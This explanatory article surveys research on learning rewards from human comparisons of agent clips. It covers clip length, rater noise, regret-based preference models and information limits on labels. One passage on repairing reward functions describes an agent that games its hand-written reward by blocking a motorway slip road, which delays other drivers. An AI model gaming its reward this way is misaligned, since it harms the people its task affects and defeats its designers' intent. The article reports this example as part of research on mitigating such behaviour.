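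Some labels will be wrong at any clip length, so most methods include some protection against them. Christiano and colleagues, for example, assumed a 10 per cent chance that an answer was random.

The 10 per cent assumption matters more for longer clips, because partial returns usually differ by more. For the two walkers, 100 steps produce a gap of 10. If a rater picks the slower one by mistake, the plain formula gives a loss of 10, and fitting will distort the reward model considerably to reduce it. With the assumption, the loss for a single label cannot exceed 3. But the assumed error rate is the same for every clip length, so it doesn't account for a rater who loses track of what happened in a long clip or sees too little to judge in a short one.

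Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built simulated raters with several human failings, so that researchers could test their algorithms against each one:

- One picks the wrong clip 10 per cent of the time.
- One chooses at random, with probabilities from the standard formula.
- One skips the question if neither clip reaches a minimum partial return.
- One calls the clips equal if their partial returns are close.
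- One is short-sighted and gives more weight to the end of the clip.

Of these raters, only the short-sighted one gives steps different weights depending on when they occur in the clip. Each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the step after it. On a 50-step clip, the last 10 steps carry 65 per cent of the weight, and the first step carries almost none. Lengthening a clip from 25 to 50 steps adds only 7 per cent to the total weight, so this rater gains little from the extra footage. Real people are probably less forgetful than that over 1.5 seconds, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that any of their raters models a person exactly.

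One study tested two algorithms, PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both did fairly well when the labels were correct but often did poorly when some were wrong. On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, training worked better with raters who skipped questions or declared ties than with a perfect rater who always chose a winner. Raters should therefore have an easy way to say they cannot tell, especially when a clip may be too short to show which behaviour is better.

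## What can a rater not see on a short clip?

A rater watching a short clip cannot see how the agent got into its situation or what happens after the last frame.

A Walker2D robot that lurches forward at two metres per second and falls after 200 steps earns a return of only 600, while one that walks steadily at one metre per second earns 2,000. If the rater sees only the first second of each run, the clips end at step 125, more than half a second before the fall. By then the lurching robot has earned 375 and the steady one 250.

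This comparison can go wrong in two ways. The rater may be unable to tell that a fall is coming, and so pick the wrong robot. Or the rater may notice the robot tipping and pick the steady one, but the standard preference model counts only the rewards inside the clip, so it treats this sensible answer as a mistake. A longer clip doesn't necessarily fix the second problem. A 250-step clip shows the fall, but the lurching robot still has the higher total reward, 600 to 500.

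Knox and colleagues illustrate the second problem with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and heads for the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out about to crash but escapes with only a scrape. The rewards in the first clip sum to zero because the car has not hit anything yet, while the scrape makes the second clip's sum negative, so partial return ranks the first clip higher. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would prefer the escape. That seems right, although they did not ask anyone.

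The escape clip also leaves out what happened before it starts. If the agent steered towards the wall a second earlier, the rater is giving it credit for getting out of trouble that it caused. The bad turn is not in the clip, so the label cannot lower the predicted reward for it, and that correction has to come from another clip that shows the turn.

Raters may have been unable to tell what was happening in short clips of the Atari game Qbert. The player clears a level by hopping around a pyramid of cubes until all of them have changed colour. Christiano and colleagues thought that confusing short clips might explain why agents trained on human labels never cleared a level. For example, a 1.7-second clip could end after the player's figure leaps off the pyramid but before it either dies or lands on a floating disc that carries it back to the top. This explanation is a guess, since they reported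 no test of Qbert with longer clips.

The problem is worst in tasks where the reward hardly varies until the end, such as chess, football or a race to a goal. In the middle of a chess game, a clip in which a player loses their queen for nothing and a clip in which the player captures the opponent's queen both have a partial return of zero.

### Adding what lies outside the clip

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which measures how much the agent's actions gave up compared with the best it could have done. Regret depends on *state values*. The value of a state is the return expected from there onward if the agent acts optimally. In a deterministic task, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, the formula is:

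regret = value of start state − (partial return + value of end state)

The first term is the most reward the agent could have collected from where it started. The bracket is the reward it collected during the clip, plus the most it can still collect from where it ended up. If every action in the clip was optimal, the two are equal and the regret is zero, but any mistake makes the regret positive.

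In the game that Knox and colleagues used to test this on people, a delivery van moves one cell at a time around a grid. Reaching the destination adds 50 to the van's total reward and ends the episode. Every other move on ordinary road subtracts 1, and driving through a roadblock subtracts 1 more. Suppose two vans start in the same cell, ten moves from the destination by the best route, which passes through one roadblock. The value of that cell is 40, which is 50 for reaching the destination, minus 9 for the earlier moves, minus 1 for the roadblock.

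In a three-step clip, van A drives directly away from the destination on clear road. Van B takes the best route and goes through the roadblock.

| | Start value | Partial return | End value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van A, driving away | 40 | −3 | 37 | 40 − (−3 + 37) = 6 |
| Van B, through the roadblock | 40 | −4 | 44 | 40 − (−4 + 44) = 0 |

Van A's partial return is higher by 1, so the standard formula gives van A a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The regret model instead puts the difference in regrets into the same formula, with the sign reversed because less regret is better, and gives van B a chance of more than 99 per cent.

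The regret of a clip is also the sum of the regrets of its steps. Each of van A's moves has a reward of −1 and leaves it one move further from its goal, so each has a regret of 2, and the three moves have a total regret of 6. In the sum, the values of the states in between cancel, so the formula includes only the values of the states at the two ends of the clip.

In the example, the partial returns differ by 1 and the end values by 7. With clips this short, most of the difference between good and bad driving appears after the clip ends. If the clips ran until both vans had arrived, no reward would be left to earn, so the end values would be zero and the van with the higher return would also have the lower regret. The two models, which disagree about short clips, therefore agree about complete runs from the same start.

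In tasks that involve chance, Knox and colleagues replace the actual outcome of each action with its expected outcome. Under this method, buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins and the partial return is high. Knox and colleagues think people can judge either the decision or the result, depending on how the question is worded.

### What people chose in the delivery game

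The test used a ten-by-ten map that also had brick roads, coins and sheep. Each move on a brick road cost 2, each coin was worth 1, and hitting a sheep cost 50 and ended the episode. Raters learned the rules as sums of money, practised driving the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. Of the 143 participants, 58 did badly on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. Knox and colleagues dropped all 93, which left 1,812 labels from 50 people.

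They then measured how well each preference model predicted the labels when given the true rewards multiplied by a scale factor. They fitted the factor on nine-tenths of the labels and calculated the loss on the rest. The last column below converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave the answer the rater chose.

| Preference model | Test loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
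|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Start value, partial return and end value, each with a fitted weight | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret improves on guessing about 1.6 times as much as partial return does. But none of the models predicts individual answers well, partly because Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which regret and partial return disagree.

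A more direct test used pairs of clips whose partial returns differed by the same amount, so partial return could not explain any pattern in the raters' choices. Raters tended to choose the clip in which the van had improved its position more, as measured by the change in state value from start to end. The rank correlation was about 0.3, which is moderate but very unlikely to be chance.

If raters followed regret exactly, they would weight partial return, end value and start value equally. In the last row of the table, the fitted weights relative to a weight of 1 for partial return were 0.94 for end value and 0.53 for start value. So raters cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about what it earned on the way, but they gave its starting point only about half the weight it should have had under regret.

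Suppose one van starts 11 moves from the destination and another starts four moves away, and both drive straight towards it on ordinary road. Neither makes a mistake, so the regret model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. The fitted weights give the nearer van a 73 per cent chance. This example quantifies Wirth and colleagues' warning about comparing runs that start in different situations.

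Knox and colleagues also trained agents on the human labels. With sets of about 180 labels or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With sets of about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model did so more often. Partial return's success depended on including clips that ended early. On the first 1,437 labels, which had no such clips, it led to driving far worse than random moves, because comparisons between clips with the same number of moves leave a constant in the reward undetermined. The regret model came close to a perfect score on the same labels.

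### How far the result carries

The raters had learned every reward and had driven the van on the map used in the test, so they knew where the destination was and could predict most of what would happen after a three-step clip. The experiment is good evidence that people take the future into account when they can predict it, but it doesn't show that they can predict it from 1.5 seconds of video of a robot.

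Regret also assumes that raters recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues designed the game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best move was hard to find from most cells, and regret still predicted the labels better. The assumption would be less plausible for a simulated robot, because few people know what a four-legged machine's fastest gait looks like. Other models, including the one in *SP3O*, assume that raters judge by what they expect to happen next, even if they are wrong.

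People lean towards regret even on pairs that nobody picked to separate the two models, at least in small grid games. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes several further experiments with three-step clips, each with a control group that was simply asked which path it preferred or which showed better behaviour. In three of these control groups, most clips came from random moves, and both clips in a pair started in the same cell. Regret matched 69 to 73 per cent of the answers, and partial return matched 54 to 60 per cent. Neither study tested clips longer than three steps, so there is no human test of whether the difference between the models shrinks as clips get longer, as the formula implies.

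### Changing the preference model

One remedy is to fit the reward with the regret model, so that a rater who takes the coming crash into account no longer counts as mistaken. But regret depends on state values, which depend on the reward function that the algorithm is learning. In principle, the algorithm would have to solve the whole task again after every small adjustment to the reward.

To estimate the optimal value quickly, Knox and colleagues generated random reward functions, found the best policy for each, and kept 70 different policies. For each policy, they recorded the expected number of ordinary moves, bricks, coins and so on when the van starts from each cell. Given a new guess at the rewards, the program can then calculate each policy's value by multiplying these counts by the guessed rewards, and it uses the highest result as its estimate of the optimal value.

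This works for a reward with six components on a 100-cell map. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that it is slower than fitting partial returns, that the loss fluctuated during training, and that a good set of policies may be hard to assemble for a complex task. CPL, the earlier method that *PAWS* builds on, avoids the calculation by learning a policy from the labels without fitting a reward first.

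Neither preference model gives the rater any more information, so the label will be wrong if the clip stops before anyone could tell that the robot will fall.

### Changing what raters do

Researchers can also ask raters to judge clips the way the formula assumes they do. Christiano and colleagues told raters to judge only what happens in the clip, which amounted to asking for partial return.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether people can follow such requests, in both directions. They tried three methods:

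- In the display experiment, a number next to each clip gave its partial return or its regret. This is only a test of principle, since the program has to know the true rewards to calculate either.
- In the training experiment, people learned to work out either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score". They then practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on 12 of them.
- In the question experiment, only the wording changed. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", raters saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

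The table gives the share of answers that agreed with each model, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that model.

| What changed | People per group | Agreement with partial return: control / steered | Agreement with regret: control / steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 39–43 | 49% / 75% | 56% / 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54% / 76% | 69% / 75% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60% / 86% | 73% / 73% |
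| Question | 9 | 55% / 65% | 70% / 69% |

The display experiment used the earlier method of choosing pairs, so the two models disagree on many of them. One model must be wrong on each of those pairs, which keeps both of the experiment's control figures low.

In all four experiments in the table, people steered towards partial return agreed with it more often than the control group did. Moving people towards regret was harder, and neither the new question nor training in a different game worked, partly because people were closer to regret to begin with and partly because regret is harder to calculate. In the experiment with two games, people trained on regret found it harder to concentrate and were less confident that they could calculate regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that these people were tired.

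In another version of the game, where tunnels sent the van to a random exit, the question about decision-making lowered agreement with regret from 66 to 61 per cent, although the drop was not statistically significant.

Each training or question group had only nine or ten people, so one person who misread the question could shift the result. The significance tests don't account for this, because they treat each of a group's 450 to 500 labels as a separate observation. The researchers also removed the data of more than half of the people who started the question experiment, because they failed comprehension and attention checks.

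In most comparisons, agents learned to drive near-optimally more often with rewards fitted to a steered group's labels than with rewards fitted to the control group's. The clearest exception was the group trained to use partial return, whose labels led to worse agents. Those labels included too few pairs in which one van arrived early, and the results improved when the researchers added 50 such pairs with simulated answers. In the different game, agents did better with the regret-trained group's labels even though those labels agreed with regret no more than the control group's did, which is a reason not to put too much weight on any one of these curves.

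Whether researchers should want raters to follow partial return is a harder question than whether they can get them to. A rater who judges only what is in the clip gives the kind of label the reward model is designed for. The crash is penalised in any clip that contains it, and the reinforcement learning algorithm can learn that speeding towards the wall leads to the crash. On this view, the rater can ignore the future without loss, provided the crash appears in enough other clips.

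However, people don't seem to like judging by partial return. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those trained on partial return rated the rule they had learned 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret. Raters who partly disagree with a rule may gradually stop following it over thousands of labels, but none of these experiments asked anyone for more than 50.

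Training raters also takes time. Judging by what the researchers paid, learning either rule added about 15 minutes per person. That is 18 seconds per label if each person gives 50 labels, several times as long as Christiano and colleagues' raters needed to answer, but less than a fifth of a second per label if each gives 5,000. Changing the question takes no extra time, so it is worth trying even for a modest effect.

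### Comparing clips from the same stage

Some of the trouble comes from pairing clips that have little in common. To open a window, a robot arm has to grasp the handle and then pull it. If one clip shows the arm approaching the handle and the other shows it pulling, the rater has to compare two different steps.

Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) call this stage misalignment in *STAIR*. They cut 20-step clips from expert runs of the window task and asked people which clip in each pair did more to achieve the goal. People clearly favoured clips from later in the run.

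Regret doesn't explain this, because an expert makes few mistakes at any stage, so all the clips should have regrets close to zero and raters should be nearly indifferent. The result fits better with the weights from the delivery game, where raters made too little allowance for a good starting position. The wording may also have contributed, since a clip in which the window opens does more for the goal almost by definition.

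A label that ranks pulling above approaching gives little information about how to approach the handle well. Luan and colleagues analysed an artificial task with 100 stages and five possible actions in each. If raters care mostly about the stage, their comparisons show which action is better only when both clips come from the same stage, which is true of about one in 100 random pairs. In the worst case, the number of labels needed grows with the square of the number of stages when pairs are random, but only in proportion to the number of stages when both clips come from the same stage.

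*STAIR* doesn't need anyone to define the stages. It trains a network to estimate how easily the current policy gets from one state to another, by learning to tell whether two states come from the same trajectory. States that the agent moves between easily count as close. STAIR favours pairs of clips that are close by this measure, which it updates as the policy improves. Luan and colleagues report that it beat existing methods on multi-stage tasks and did about as well on single-stage ones.

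The artificial task makes the case for same-stage pairs look stronger than it is, because its agent moves on to the next stage whatever it does. A real robot arm can hover next to the handle indefinitely. Comparing clips from different stages can teach the reward model that pulling is worth more than hovering, and an algorithm that used only same-stage pairs would need another way to learn this.

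Pairing by stage mainly helps with the cut at the start of the clip. It makes the two starting positions more alike, as Wilson and colleagues' shared starts did, but doesn't require a special simulator. It helps less with the cut at the end, because two arms may both be holding the handle when their clips stop, and one may lose its grip a moment later.

### Showing the whole run

The remaining option is to compare whole trajectories instead of clips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) does this in three of its four tasks, citing the mismatch between partial return and human judgment. Its method uses comparisons to learn a correction to a flawed, hand-written reward function.

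In one task, an agent controls a group of self-driving cars joining a motorway, and the hand-written reward is the average speed of all the vehicles. The agent learns to block the slip road so that traffic already on the motorway keeps moving fast. A short clip of the motorway might show nothing wrong, because the harm is the delay to drivers stuck behind the blockage, which builds up over time.

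Showing raters whole runs removes the cut at the end, but regret and partial return can still rank two runs differently. If one delivery van starts next to the destination and another starts across the map, the first can drive badly and still have the higher return. In tasks that involve chance, a lucky run can also have a higher return than one with better decisions. The two models are certain to agree only if the task is deterministic and both runs start in the same state and continue until the episode ends.

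Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that whole trajectories make credit assignment harder, and a motorway run lasts 300 steps. The hand-written reward helps narrow down which steps led to the rater's preference. When that reward ranks two runs the same way as the rater, the method discourages any change to the rewards in either run. When it ranks them the wrong way round, the method favours lowering rewards in the losing run over raising them in the winning one. The correction therefore concentrates on steps that the hand-written reward overvalued. An agent that learns its reward only from comparisons has no hand-written reward to start from.

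A program labelled the comparisons in these experiments, so it was practical to use many of them. For the motorway task, the method compared each of 19 runs from one policy with each of 19 runs from another, which makes 361 comparisons in each round of training. At ten seconds per comparison, a person would need about an hour per round. In another task, in which the agent sets lockdown rules during a pandemic, 79 runs from each policy made 6,241 comparisons, or about 17 hours per round. A person could save time by watching each of the 38 motorway runs once and ranking them, but even a perfect ranking would not show which of the 300 steps in a run determined its rank.

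## How much does one label reveal as clips get longer?

A rater sees more in a longer clip but still gives only one answer. Leaving ties aside, that answer carries at most one bit of information, whether the clips last ten steps or a thousand. It carries a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If one answer had a 73 per cent chance, the label carries 0.84 bits on average, and if it had a 99.3 per cent chance, only 0.06.

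Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare a question whose answer is easy to predict to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how strong either player is. They studied which pairs of language-model answers people should compare, but they used the same preference formula as research on clips.

An unpredictable answer can be uninformative too. If two robots differ only slightly, a rater comparing single steps chooses almost at random, so one label reveals almost nothing about the size of the difference. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes how unpredictable a label is from how much information it carries about the reward. Raters may split evenly because two options are equally good, or because they cannot detect a real difference. A good clip length makes the difference large enough to affect the answer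 but not so large that the answer is certain.

### A steady lead

Take the two Walker2D robots from earlier, whose rewards differ by *g* = 0.1 at every step. Over *n* steps, their partial returns differ by *ng*, and the standard formula gives the faster robot a probability *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*ng*)) of winning. Statisticians measure how precisely a label can pin down *g* with a quantity called Fisher information, which in this case is

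information = *n*² × *p*(1 − *p*)

A small change in *g* changes the partial-return gap by *n* times as much and the probability by *np*(1 − *p*) times as much. The change in probability is the signal, and the noise is the randomness of the answer, which has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Squaring the signal and dividing by the variance gives the formula, *n*²*p*(1 − *p*). As clips get longer, *n*² grows, but *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks towards zero because the answer becomes certain.

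The table applies the formula to the two walkers. It is an original calculation for this example, not an experimental result. The last column shows how many labels are needed to estimate *g* with a standard error (typical error) of 0.02.

| Steps in clip | Chance that the faster robot wins | Information per label | Information per step watched | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10,000 |
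| 10 | 73% | 20 | 2.0 | 130 |
| 15 | 82% | 34 | 2.2 | 75 |
| 24 | 92% | 44 | 1.8 | 57 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 17 | 0.33 | 150 |
| 100 | 99.995% | 0.45 | 0.0045 | 5,500 |

A label reveals most at 24 steps, where the slower robot still wins about one comparison in twelve. By 100 steps, a label reveals little more than one on a single step. The last figure in the table is optimistic, because the slower robot would win only about once in 22,000 comparisons. 5,500 labels would therefore usually all favour the faster robot, and they would then set no upper limit on the fitted gap.

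Dividing by *n* gives the information per step watched, which peaks near 15 steps. The same optimum appears in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015), a guide to planning experiments with outcomes such as whether an insecticide kills a beetle. For a simple yes-or-no trial, the most efficient design tests doses at which the chance of a yes is 17.6 or 82.4 per cent. The optima match because both problems involve maximising *ng* × *p*(1 − *p*).

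For human raters, the best clip length is closer to 24 steps than to 15, because each answer takes a fixed amount of time however long the clip is. If that time is 2.5 seconds, as assumed earlier, and clips play at 40 steps per second, information per hour is highest at about 22 steps.

These lengths suit only a gap of 0.1. The best length per label is 2.4 divided by the gap, which is about 5 steps for a gap of 0.5 and 240 steps for a gap of 0.01. Nobody knows the gap in advance, and a clip that is too long loses more information than one that is too short by the same factor. For the two walkers, a 6-step clip, a quarter of the best length, gives 19 per cent of the information that the best length would, but a 96-step clip, four times the best length, gives only 1.4 per cent. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* reports a similar imbalance. A design built for an effect four times as large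 as the real one was 42 per cent efficient, but one built for an effect a quarter as large was only 6 per cent efficient.

### Which is better, and by how much

Long clips are still excellent for finding out which robot is better, since one label on a 100-step clip almost always identifies the faster walker. Xing shows that information about which option is better keeps growing as the gap between them widens. Only information about the size of the gap saturates.

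An agent needs the sizes to make trade-offs. One-sided labels can show that speed is good and falling is bad, but not how much risk of falling an extra metre per second is worth.

Response times might supply some of the missing information. Xing analysed an existing dataset in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was, partly because each bar was equally likely to be the closer one. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging a robot is harder than judging an angle, and people comparing clips may spend most of the response time watching them. But programs that collect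 labels can record response times with almost no extra work.

### Leads that change hands

In real clips, one robot rarely keeps a steady lead. Suppose that at each step one of the two robots, chosen at random, is ahead by 0.1. After 100 steps, one robot will typically have led for about 55 steps and trailed for 45. Most of the differences cancel, so the partial returns differ by about 1, and the better clip has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. With a steady lead, the difference would be 10 and the chance 99.995 per cent.

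The answer is no longer certain, but much of the footage is wasted, because a label on this 100-step clip gives only as much information about the size of the gap as a label on a 10-step clip with a steady lead. The typical difference in partial returns now grows with the square root of *n*, so it doesn't reach 2.4 until 576 steps.

With random leads, a label keeps revealing more as clips grow to hundreds of steps, but it always reveals less per step. Christiano and colleagues reported the same pattern in 2017. With a steady lead, this pattern would hold only between about 15 and 24 steps. Most real clips probably fall between the two cases, since a robot moving faster now will usually still be faster a tenth of a second later.

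Another kind of balance makes long clips more useful. Suppose one robot is faster throughout, the other is steadier throughout, and the two advantages are worth exactly the same. The partial returns are then equal at every length, so the answer never becomes predictable. Each label helps establish how much steadiness a given amount of speed is worth. Under the formula Shen and colleagues use, the information about this exchange rate grows with *n*² and doesn't level off, so a label on a 50-step clip provides as much of it as 2,500 labels on single steps. Saturation therefore depends on how one-sided a pair is as well as on clip length.

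### Rating an episode in parts

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) analyzed how saturation affects an agent over the whole course of training. They cut an episode of *H* steps into *m* equal parts. A simulated rater gives each part a thumbs up with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*R*)), where *R* is the partial return of that part, and a thumbs down otherwise. The reward for each step is between −*r*max and *r*max.

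The algorithm uses the ratings to estimate a reward for every combination of state and action. It then adds random noise to each estimate, more where it has less data, and follows the best policy for the noisy rewards. The noise makes the agent try actions whose rewards are still uncertain.

Du and colleagues measure the result by *regret*, in a different sense from the regret of a clip. Here it means the total return that the agent loses during learning, compared with an agent that acts optimally from the first episode. They prove an upper bound on this loss that contains the factor

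exp(*H* *r*max / 2*m*)

They also prove that on the hardest tasks, no algorithm can avoid a factor almost as large. With 100 steps and a maximum reward of 0.1, the factor is 148 if the rater gives one rating for the whole episode. It falls to 1.6 if the rater gives one rating for every ten steps.

To see where the factor comes from, suppose one policy earns 0.1 at every step and another earns 0.09. Over a whole episode of 100 steps, they earn 10 and 9, so they get a thumbs up 99.995 and 99.988 per cent of the time. An agent would need a huge number of episodes to notice the difference. Over ten steps, they earn 1 and 0.9 and get a thumbs up 73 and 71 per cent of the time, a difference that is much easier to detect. For a partial return of 10, the information in a rating shrinks by a factor of roughly exp(10), or 22,000. Estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the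 information, so regret grows by a factor of about 148, the square root of 22,000.

Du and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small artificial task with nine states, five actions and 100-step episodes. The maximum reward was 0.5, and each run lasted 30,000 episodes. Regret fell rapidly as they raised the number of parts from 1 towards 100. With one part, the theoretical factor is about 70 billion. Actual regret cannot grow that much, because an agent can lose at most 100 per episode, but a factor that large means the agent learns almost nothing in the time it has.

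The same pattern holds when the agent also has to learn how its actions change the state, though that learning adds another source of loss that cutting the episode does not remove.

### What finer cuts cost

Ten parts per episode also means ten ratings per episode, so the fall from 148 to 1.6 does not mean less human effort. The lower bound also contains the square root of *m*, which rises as the parts get shorter. This is because, in the hard task behind the bound, one early choice makes every later step slightly better or worse, like the faster walker's steady lead, and a very short part contains too little of that difference to affect the rating much.

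The next table combines these effects for 100 steps and a maximum reward of 0.1. The values come from the lower bound, in a calculation that omits an arbitrarily small constant in the exponent. Only their relative sizes within a column are meaningful.

| Parts per episode | Steps per part | Exponential factor | Loss per episode, for a fixed number of episodes | Loss per episode, for a fixed number of ratings |
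|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 148 | 148 | 148 |
| 2 | 50 | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| 5 | 20 | 2.7 | 6.1 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 16 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 26 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.05 | 11 | 105 |

If episodes are scarce and ratings are unlimited, 10-step parts do best. If ratings are scarce, 20-step parts do best, and rating each step separately is nearly as bad as rating the whole episode once. The two lengths are close to the walkers' 15 and 24 steps because the proof uses nearly the same calculation, with a simple exponential in place of *p*(1 − *p*).

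This table describes the hardest tasks, so in an ordinary task regret does not necessarily rise when episodes are cut into more parts. The experiment with nine states could not show whether it does. With a maximum reward of 0.5, the figures for a fixed number of episodes would be lowest at 50 parts and only 10 per cent higher at 100.

### If the rater reports a number

Du and colleagues also studied a rater who reports the sum of the rewards in each part instead of a thumbs up or down. With this feedback, cutting the episode makes hardly any difference. Neither the upper nor the lower bound on regret depends on *m*, apart from logarithmic terms, and regret stayed nearly flat in their experiments as *m* varied.

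A label that reports a clip's total reward as a number doesn't saturate, because a sum of 10 is as easy to distinguish from 9 as a sum of 1 is from 0. The remaining obstacle is noise, which one model treats as an independent random error added to the reported sum at every step. If each error has a variance of 1, a single report on 100 steps has a variance of 100. Splitting those steps into ten reports gives each a variance of 10, but their total still has a variance of 100. The agent's regret depends on the return over the whole episode, so the finer reports help little.

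The result depends on where the errors come from. A person who scores a clip out of ten probably makes one error of judgement per score, not one per step. If that error is equally large for clips of every length, scoring ten short clips adds ten errors to the total, while scoring one long clip adds only one, so longer clips would be better. Most people also can't report a sum of rewards. This version of the model is mainly useful because it shows that the exponential penalty comes from reducing the sum to a yes or a no.

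### Equal and unequal cuts

The 2025 analysis requires a separate reward for each state and action, which is impractical when there are too many states to list. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, such as a robot's speed and tilt. The agent learns one weight per feature, so what it learns in one state also applies in others.

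They found that with thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels, the bound again contains exp(*H* *r*max / 2*m*). A lower bound with the same factor applies when the maximum reward is at least 0.5. With numerical sums, the number of parts again has little effect.

They tested this on a 24-step task, and regret fell substantially as they raised the number of parts from 1 to 24. Regret would have been lowest at two or three parts if the calculation for the hardest tasks had applied here. The difference probably arises because each action in this task earns its own reward, 0.1 if it is good and nothing if it is bad, and doesn't affect what happens next. An agent that is still learning mixes good and bad actions within the same part, so their effects partly cancel, and shorter parts separate them.

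Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose where to cut the trajectory after seeing all of it. In their bound, each part adds a term that grows exponentially with the part's length, so one long part can add more than all the others combined. For a trajectory of 100 steps with a maximum reward of 0.1, changing four parts from 25 steps each to 10, 10, 10 and 70 makes the main length-dependent factor in the bound about 4.4 times as large. For any fixed number of parts, this factor is smallest when the parts are equal in length.

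Their experiments agreed with the bound. With four or six parts, regret was lowest when the parts were equal in length, and it generally rose as they became more uneven, especially when one part was very long.

This is weak evidence against cutting at meaningful moments, such as when a robot arm grasps a handle. The experiments used the same pattern of unequal cuts in every episode, so they did not test cuts that follow events. The bound also assumes that every step could earn the maximum reward. A long stretch in which little reward can be earned would not saturate a rating, so cutting it finely would waste labels. Liu and colleagues say that equal cuts are best under the usual method of analysis, but leave open whether a better algorithm or proof could benefit from unequal ones.

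### From single ratings to pairs

The raters in both of these papers judge one part at a time, while most preference-based reinforcement learning compares two clips. A large partial return is enough to saturate a single rating, but a comparison saturates only when the two partial returns differ by a large amount. For example, a Walker2D robot that stands still for 50 steps earns about 50 for staying upright, so by the formula it would get a thumbs up almost every time. If two such clips are compared, the rewards for staying upright cancel and either clip is equally likely to be preferred. The figure of 148 therefore doesn't apply to comparisons.

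Comparisons can still suffer from the same exponential loss. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) finds it in comparisons of language-model answers and traces it to pairs with a large gap in reward. If a greatly improved model's answers are always compared with those of its original version, they win nearly every time, and the labels reveal little about how to improve the model further. The paper's method periodically replaces the comparison model with a newer version. The paper proves that the number of labels needed then grows with the seventh power of the range of rewards instead of exponentially, which is an improvement when the range is large.

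The equivalent for clips would be to pair agents of similar skill. The clips would then differ less per step, so they could be longer before the answers became predictable. But people find similar clips hard to tell apart, so the most even pairs would not be the best choice.

### From the formula to people

These calculations assume that raters follow the formula exactly at every length. That is doubtful for a 24-step clip of Walker2D, which lasts only 0.19 seconds at normal speed.

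If people respond to the average gap per step instead of the sum, as the simulated rater in *RIME* does, longer clips need not make their answers more certain, and there may be no saturation. Random errors, however, make labels on long clips less informative. If raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the information in a 50-step label falls from 17 to 1.7, because most of the rare labels that favour the slower robot are then mistakes.

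The best clip length also depends on how strongly people respond to differences in reward. If they respond only a tenth as strongly as the formula assumes, the best length per label for the two walkers becomes 240 steps, or about two seconds. People may also differ in how strongly they respond. In the experiment with tilted bars, the most sensitive participant responded six times as strongly to a given difference as the least sensitive one. If raters of clips vary as much, the best clip for one person could be six times as long as the best clip for another.

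## Do rewards learned from clips add up correctly over an episode?

Labels constrain the sums of predicted rewards over clips, but the agent maximises the sum over a whole episode, so an error that hardly matters over a clip can become large over an episode. Suppose the reward model overrates one gait by 0.01 per step. Over a 50-step clip, the error adds up to 0.5, which raises the predicted probability that this clip is preferred to an equally good one from 50 to 62 per cent. Over a 1,000-step episode, it adds up to 10, so the agent would choose this gait over one whose true return is 9 higher. Independent errors of the same typical size would mostly cancel, leaving about 0.3 over the whole episode. But a neural network makes similar predictions for similar states, so an error about one stride will probably recur at every stride.

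More labels can reduce this kind of error, because the error makes some predictions about clips wrong. But the labels must determine the difference over 50 steps to within 0.05 to estimate the difference between two 1,000-step returns to within 1. Another kind of error doesn't change any predictions about clips, so more labels of the same kind cannot reduce it.

### The constant that labels cannot reveal

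Suppose the reward model adds the same number *c* to the reward of every step. A clip of *n* steps then has a partial return of *R* + *cn* instead of *R*. If both clips in a pair have *n* steps, the difference between them is

(R1 + cn) − (R2 + cn) = R1 − R2

The standard preference formula uses only this difference, so the predicted probabilities and the loss are the same for every value of *c*. When both clips have the same length, neither longer clips nor more careful raters help determine *c*.

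If all episodes have the same length, adding a constant *c* to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best. Over 1,000 steps, it adds 1,000*c* to the return of every policy. But if the agent's behaviour affects how long the episode lasts, the constant can change which policy is best.

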